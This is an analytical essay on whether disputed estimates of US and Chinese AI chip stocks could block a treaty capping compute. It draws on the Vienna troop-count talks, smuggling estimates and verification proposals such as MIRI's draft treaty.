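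The hardest rule to agree on would probably be the one that assigns each chip to a country. A chip located in Malaysia may be owned by an American cloud company and used by a Chinese AI developer that rents it, so it could be counted toward any of the three countries. Epoch AI assigns rented hardware to the cloud company, and in September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of who uses it (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared countries by the location of their computing clusters, but cautions that location does not determine who uses them.

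Counting chips by owner rather than by location could move millions of them from one country's total to another's. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Applied to the world total, these shares give 14.4 million for the United States and 2 million for China. But large cloud providers with headquarters in the United States own about 16 million, according to a calculation from Epoch AI's data in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Counting by owner would therefore add at least 1.6 million to the American total, equal to about 80 per cent of the stock located in China.

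Counting chips by use could put China ahead of the United States. The same article puts the cloud compute that Chinese companies might be renting at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Adding the hardware in China would give Chinese users between 2.7 and 11 million. At the upper end, China would rank first, with only 7 million of the American-owned total left for everyone else. The 9 million is an upper limit, not a likely figure. It is the most that could go to Chinese customers after subtracting what American AI developers rent. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish the number and, according to the article, apparently do not give it to the US government either.

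### Counting by type or by use

A rule based on chip type covers every chip above a certain performance, whatever its owner does with it. American export controls have worked this way since October 2022. A rule based on use would cover only the chips that train or run the most advanced AI models. The negotiators in Vienna faced a similar choice between counting everyone in army uniform and counting everyone who did an army's work.

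If a cap is meant to limit the most capable AI, counting chips by use serves that aim better than counting by type. The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a rule based on type would also cover many chips that do other work. But an owner can change a chip's use with software, without moving it. An inspector who can read a chip's model number still could not tell from the hardware what it had been used for a week earlier.

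Outsiders also know less about how chips are used than about how many are sold. Epoch AI describes its estimates of the chips that leading developers use as more tentative than its standard data. If the two sides declared chips by use, they would have to rely on the developers' own records and agree on which models were advanced enough to count. Counting chips by type seems more practical for a baseline, even though it includes chips that a government has little reason to limit.

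### How outsiders estimate a stock

Estimates of chip stocks usually start from the manufacturer's revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion from data-centre computing products in its fiscal year to January 2025, and $111 billion in the first three quarters of the next. It does not consistently break these sales down by model, so Epoch AI divides them using the company's remarks to investors and estimated prices. The price used makes a large difference to the count, since a billion dollars buys 40,000 chips at $25,000 each but about 33,000 at $30,000.

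The margins of error for a single model in a single quarter can be wider than those the CIA gave for soldiers. The estimate of 215,200 A100s has a range of 165,500 to 279,450, which is 23 per cent below the central figure to 30 per cent above it. Errors for different models partly cancel out because Nvidia's total revenue is known, so analysts who assign too much of it to one model must assign too little to another.

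Production provides a check on these figures. An advanced AI chip needs processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor) and a factory that can package them together. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much silicon, memory and packaging capacity the estimated sales would have required and compares this with industry estimates of supply. If the sales would have needed more memory than the world's factories made, the sales estimate must be too high.

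Analysts then have to work out who bought the chips and where they went. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. It estimates national shares from customs records, since factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips and most of these chips must cross a border to reach their buyers.

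Satellite images and company announcements can confirm individual data centres, but these make up only part of the total. Epoch AI's databases of clusters and data centres cover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster capacity, according to Tech Jack Solutions' technology briefing *Epoch AI*. Coverage of China is especially poor. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the data to compare countries but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the figures included only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

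### The newest estimates for the United States and China

The American lead in AI compute is large and still growing. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent over the period since 2022. The estimate of the American stock, about 14 million H100 equivalents, is out of date because Google's TPU shipments in one later quarter added another 2 million to the world total.

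Analysts can observe Nvidia's total sales well, but must infer more about chips that a company has made for its own use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. This range for one American company spans 1.4 million H100 equivalents, more than half of China's estimated stock.

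Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a total for China of almost 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production account for about 1.2 million, and smuggling for an estimated 660,000. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The true range is wider, because this calculation treats the 1.2 million as exact. The total of 1.9 million is close to the 2 million obtained from the import shares, but both come from the same group and partly from the same data. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the same unit by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also stresses how variable such estimates are.

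In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, well over half of what all of China probably had at the end of 2025.

A change in export policy could alter China's total by more than the whole range of error. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as the H100, so the shipments would more than double the stock of 1.9 million. But licensed exports on this scale would leave records, so American officials would know roughly how many chips had gone.

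### Chinese production

Chinese factories also make AI chips, and outsiders have no sales records for these chips comparable to Nvidia's. Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, shipped an estimated 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

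An estimate based on silicon alone gives a very different result. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, started from the capacity of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. It put SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers (the discs that are cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year.

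The two estimates do not contradict each other, because a processor without memory is not a finished AI chip. China lacks high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2026. The number of finished Chinese chips therefore depends mainly on how much memory Huawei can make, has stockpiled or can obtain abroad, which outsiders can only infer. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Overlooking that smuggling would cause a small error in a world total but a very large one in China's, because there would be roughly ten times as many Chinese-made chips as expected.

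Converting those chips into H100 equivalents adds more uncertainty. Huawei has become China's largest source of AI compute by rated specifications, but Epoch AI cautions that these may not match real performance. If an Ascend chip does less useful work than its rating implies, China's effective stock is smaller than a declaration based on ratings would show, even if the chips are counted accurately.

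### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He meant smuggling into China, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. His admission confirms that chips are smuggled but doesn't establish how many.

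Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. It first added up the chips in allegations from indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025. The total was 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

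Neither case gives a firm count of chips in China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total arrived. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites may be outside China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached the country. Senators from both parties pressed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that Nvidia was still investigating, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The Megaspeed case suggests that although a manufacturer knows what it sold, even Nvidia can lose track of tens of thousands of chips.

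To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, the analysts had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They used a range from 10 to 80 per cent, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were accurate, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2.8 million. After discounting allegations that may be false or exaggerated, they got a median estimate of 530,000.

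The other method estimates sales inside China, where reporters have interviewed dealers, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The analysts assumed that there were between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips that year. The lowest values give a total of 4,000 chips and the highest give 2.4 million, though neither total is likely. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents for the two years, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

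Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended its estimate to 2025. The table gives central figures in H100 equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
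| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Part of the difference comes from the unit. For both years together, Epoch AI's figure is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents but only 23 per cent higher in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers were moving newer and more powerful chips. The overlap between the ranges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its model of the Chinese market largely from CNAS. An error in the assumptions about dealers would therefore affect all three estimates.

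Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median estimate.

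Such gaps can also come from counting rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. They explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The trade figures also include ordinary servers, which the export controls do not cover. The paper's evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips is their price, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 for those from Malaysia and Indonesia.

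Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At 700 watts each, that would be about 2.1 million H100s, three times Epoch AI's median estimate. But the figure dates from December 2026, almost a year after the period Epoch AI covered. If it includes power for servers and cooling, the number of chips would be much lower. If many of the chips are newer models, each would count as more than one H100.

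## Whether a disputed chip count could block a cap on compute

Suppose that the United States and China each agreed to hold no more than a fixed amount of AI hardware. The Vienna talks suggest an argument for why they might never sign the treaty:

1. A cap needs a baseline.
2. The baseline has to come from what each government declares.
3. The other government will have its own estimate, which contradicts the declaration.
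4. Closing the gap takes disclosures that governments refuse to make.

All four were roughly true of soldiers in Central Europe in 1976. Whether they hold for chips depends on what the cap is meant to prevent and on which chips are in dispute.

### An illustrative dispute

The numbers in this example are invented. Country A declares a compute stock of 2 million H100 equivalents. Country B's intelligence agencies estimate A's stock at 3 million. Both countries accept a ceiling of 1.5 million.

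| Country A | Stock | Cut to reach 1.5 million | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own declaration | 2 million | 500,000 | 25 per cent |
| By B's estimate | 3 million | 1.5 million | 50 per cent |

If A has 3 million chips, as B believes, and gives up only 500,000, it keeps 2.5 million, a million more than the treaty allows. If A has 2 million, as it says, and gives up 1.5 million, it keeps 500,000, a third of what the treaty allows. As in Vienna, the required cuts differ by as much as the two sides' counts.

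But a ceiling on chips might well be higher than current stocks, because stocks are growing so fast. With a ceiling of 5 million, A could add 3 million by its own count and 2 million by B's. Neither government would have to scrap any chips at first, so B could sign without accepting A's figure. The dispute would return when A's declared stock came near the ceiling. If that stock grew at the recent world rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would do so in about nine months.

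### Whether a cap needs a baseline

NATO needed a starting figure because it could not count the soldiers who remained after a withdrawal. For a cap on compute, a reliable inventory of the remaining chips could replace that figure.

Most published proposals do not set a national ceiling. The best-developed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. A country could own any number of chips as long as inspectors could see how they were being used.

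They still want governments to track down old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and not only on their share of the total. Under such a treaty, the parties would not have to agree on a total or calculate cuts from it, but each would need evidence that the other had left out very few chips. Governments would therefore have to prove a negative, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the main challenges of verifying an AI agreement.

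### Declarations and other sources

In the simplest scheme, governments report which data centres house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of where they are and who owns them. Inspectors then check that a random sample of the listed chips is in place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered this technically feasible immediately, though politically difficult. If owners might move chips between visits, cameras and perimeter controls could monitor the chips continuously. Chips that could securely report their own location were then at least two years away.

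A sample from a registry cannot reveal chips that the registry omits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared computing from showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Three of its six layers of verification use devices in or around the chips. The other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) can also help to find hidden sites, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

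MIRI's draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, with serial numbers where available. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. They must keep counting broken chips until an international body certifies their destruction, so nobody could explain a shortfall by claiming that the missing chips had failed.

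An appendix to the draft gives a less optimistic timetable. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest clusters would take up to two years. The first full register would therefore probably have gaps even if every government were honest.

However, governments would not have to rely on declarations alone. Chips, unlike Polish soldiers, are sold, so chip makers and server companies have sales records, and MIRI would let inspectors check samples of those records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public information already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten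 expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

A million chips is a small share of the world's stock but more than half of what China probably had at the end of 2025, so rivals could still hold very different estimates. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that even if a country honestly tracks all its hardware, it still has to convince its rivals that nothing is missing.

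Sales records would let the two sides argue about specific chips. In Vienna, negotiators had two national totals and no way to tell which soldiers accounted for the difference. B could produce the serial numbers of chips sold to A's companies and ask where each one was. This would not work for smuggled chips, which may have left no formal records, or for chips that A makes itself, because A controls the production records.

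Without records, inspectors would have to find the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside. If a government was concealing its sites, the researchers could not rule out hidden sites holding the equivalent of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

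Hiding the disputed million chips in A would be much harder. By the same figures, A would need about a hundred sites of 10,000 chips and roughly a gigawatt of electricity to run them. It could store the chips in a warehouse, where they would draw no power, but it could not use them until it installed them.

### What governments would have to disclose

Figures for individual Soviet divisions would have shown NATO which ones could fight at short notice. A list of commercial data centres would reveal less, since the owners advertise many of them and intelligence agencies probably know of the largest. Baker and colleagues also consider declaring who owns chips less sensitive than declaring what the chips are doing.

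Barnett warns that governments may refuse to include chips held in sensitive military data centres, and may build up secret stocks if they expect a ban. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access to such sites and use more automated monitoring, though MIRI concedes that unequal treatment might look unfair. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. MIRI also sees an advantage in concentrating chips, because other countries could disable them more easily, but a general staff would probably see that as a reason to keep some chips off the list.

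If Beijing declared the smuggled chips in China, it would confirm that its companies had evaded American export controls and might expose the dealers who supplied the chips. If it left them out, Washington would have good reason to reject the total. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline could help. It could also help if governments bought chips from their owners or offered the owners cheap electricity in monitored facilities, as MIRI suggests.

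Governments could therefore probably agree on most of the commercial stock, because the disclosures would do them little harm. They would have much more trouble agreeing on military and smuggled chips. If B's extra million were mainly those, A might refuse to settle the question for much the same reasons as the Soviet general staff.

MIRI's draft would allow challenge inspections in such cases, meaning visits to sites that another party finds suspicious. But the council that approves them would at first consist only of the United States and China and would take active decisions by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, leave open how the parties would resolve disputes or respond to a violation.

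### A hidden stock over time

Suppose B is right and A has hidden a million H100 equivalents. Suppose also that the hidden chips keep working and that inspectors track every new chip. The table shows the hidden chips' share of A's true total if either the declared stock doubles each year, which is slower than recent world growth, or production halts.

| | Declared stock with growth | Hidden share with growth | Hidden share under a halt |
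|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 2 million | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| After one year | 4 million | 20 per cent | 33 per cent |
| After two years | 8 million | 11 per cent | 33 per cent |
| After three years | 16 million | 6 per cent | 33 per cent |

A false declaration soon matters less to the balance between the two countries if chip stocks keep growing, but under a halt it matters as much after three years as on the first day. A treaty that made country A cut its declared stock to 1.5 million would raise the hidden share to 40 per cent. If the treaty stopped expansion but let owners replace worn-out chips, the hidden share would slowly fall, because A could not openly replace its hidden chips.

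The share matters if the cap is meant to keep two rivals in balance, but the number of hidden chips matters more if the cap is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. That number is a million in every row. MIRI's appendix calculates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The next table extends the calculation to a larger cluster and to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

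| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |

(The figures assume that all the chips work on one task at half their peak speed, which would be difficult for a million of them.)

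Governments could probably tolerate hidden clusters of a few thousand chips under the higher limit, but under the lower one, a hundred chips in a container could be enough to violate the treaty within four months.

These times would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates of up to a factor of sixty. At the lower rate, a result that takes a 10,000-chip cluster 3.2 years today would take about six weeks with the methods available three years from now. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as hardware. But inspectors can review training methods only on chips they monitor, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that such reviews could not prevent a secret data centre from developing and using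 better methods.

Letting the declared stock grow can also make an agreement harder to enforce over time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, recommends that the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count the chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a similar pause, in which both countries stop improving their best AI but keep adding chips. In his example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it broke the deal at the start, but under six months if it waited two years. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond. After about 19 months, deterring a violation would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to almost 32 months.

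Gan's numbers describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. In that scenario, growth makes a hidden stock less important but makes the declared stock more dangerous if the deal collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, defends growth in compute under a coordinated deal. But it rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project, and calls for advance measures to make arms control easier if the deal breaks down.

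### Caps that need no agreed total

The parties could limit new production instead of existing stocks. MIRI's draft lets its council set an annual maximum, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. If A could add 500,000 H100 equivalents a year, its hidden million would equal two years of permitted production. Equal production limits would also preserve existing leads until the older chips wore out. By current estimates, the United States has about 12 million more H100 equivalents than China, so Beijing could object to such a limit much as NATO objected to equal percentage cuts.

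Registration from a fixed date would cover only chips made after that date. No one would have to declare a baseline, but A could keep using all 3 million of its existing chips without inspection, including the 2 million it would have been willing to declare. If its total doubled each year, the old chips would still make up a quarter of it after two years. Governments would also have a strong incentive to buy as many chips as possible before the date, the stockpiling that Barnett fears.

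Exporting countries could start part of this work without a treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that could be in place in about a year, covering where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. They suggest that these checks could also help monitor a later agreement. The United States would then begin negotiations with better records of the chips it had exported, though not of chips made in China.

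A limit on each training run or facility restricts how chips are used, so two governments could accept it even if they disagreed about national totals. A million hidden chips would defeat the limit, because A could use them to run a prohibited project where no inspector visited. A could also divide the work among small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, connected to do the work of one with 100,000. Each centre would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, too little to attract attention. They think a government willing to break a treaty would accept an extra cost of, say, 30 per cent.

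Tolerance bands would let the parties sign despite a small disagreement. In the example, a 10 per cent band around a ceiling of 1.5 million chips would permit 1.65 million, but B would still believe that A had 2.5 million after its cut. A band wide enough to cover the dispute would have to be about 67 per cent, which would let A legally keep its hidden million. Wide margins mattered little in the 1992 agreement on troops in Europe because most armies were shrinking anyway, but few governments seem likely to want fewer chips.

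It might make more sense to define the tolerance by time. In Gan's example, deterrence works as long as the other country has at least 6.9 months to respond. If governments accepted that figure and treated 10<sup>27</sup> operations as the danger point, they could tolerate a hidden cluster of up to about 56,000 H100 equivalents, which would take 6.9 months to perform that many operations. Better training methods would lower this limit every year, so the parties would have to keep revising it.

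Finally, both countries could freeze their stocks and let inspectors establish the totals afterwards. NATO proposed something similar in 1985, when it offered to withdraw a few thousand troops before the two sides had agreed on data. A freeze would be especially useful for chips. Without one, at the recent growth rate, a national stock would grow by almost half in the 120 days that MIRI allows for the first register, so the total would change while inspectors counted it. But A's hidden share would stay at 33 per cent for as long as the freeze lasted, so A would gain by drawing out the inspections. The parties would have to agree on access before the freeze began, and the 1985 offer failed on that point.

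Of these designs, only the production limit and the fixed date avoid the search for old chips, because both let governments keep them. The limits on training runs work without a national total but depend most heavily on finding hidden clusters. The best combination is probably to track new production first, register the large clusters quickly, and set a training limit high enough that small clusters not yet found could not reach it in time. That combination would not be enough if the dangerous level of training is as low as MIRI fears.

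### Where chips differ from soldiers

Chips may cause less trouble than troops did, mainly because a country cannot easily make new ones in secret. A government that promised to reduce its army could recruit again the next year, so NATO would have had to keep counting. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track all new chip production, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (governments can deny others access to it).

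The United States has better access to sales records than China does, however. Most of the advanced chips in China were designed by American companies, so Washington could check much of a Chinese declaration against records within its own jurisdiction. Beijing has no such records for the chips that Google orders for its own data centres. It would have to rely on American declarations and inspections, or get access to the suppliers' records through the treaty.

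Other differences make chips harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, but notes that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot find them. Chips also become obsolete within a few years. This makes an old hidden stock less important, but the parties would have to keep revising how much each model counts towards the total.

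Unlike soldiers, chips can also be used remotely from other countries. The US House Select Committee on China describes Chinese developers as dependent on foreign cloud computing. A ceiling on chips located in China would not limit that computing. MIRI's draft would address this by requiring monitoring of what chips do at the site, whoever rents them, and would allow a ban on renting to countries outside the treaty.

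Private ownership of chips makes honest counting mistakes more likely. The Soviet general staff presumably knew how many soldiers it had, even if it declared fewer, but Washington would depend on what companies reported. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could take over property if necessary, with the compensation the Constitution requires. Public resistance could be considerable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, one of the most common objections to Plan A was that tracking all the chips would create a "global panopticon".

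A violation would also be harder to undo. If NATO had found 50,000 extra Soviet soldiers, Moscow could have sent them home. If a hidden cluster trains a dangerous model, its owner can copy the model and run it on a few chips, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy has been deleted. NATO could have tolerated some uncertainty about clerks and drivers, but governments that feared a single secret training run might demand a more exact inventory than anyone sought in Vienna.

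Some critics think counting is the wrong problem to solve. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap verification logic" of arms control to a general-purpose technology. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States and China would disagree mainly about who kept the lead and who inspected military-linked sites. He thinks the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. If he is right, a more accurate count could make a treaty harder to sign, because each government would know more precisely how much it was giving up.
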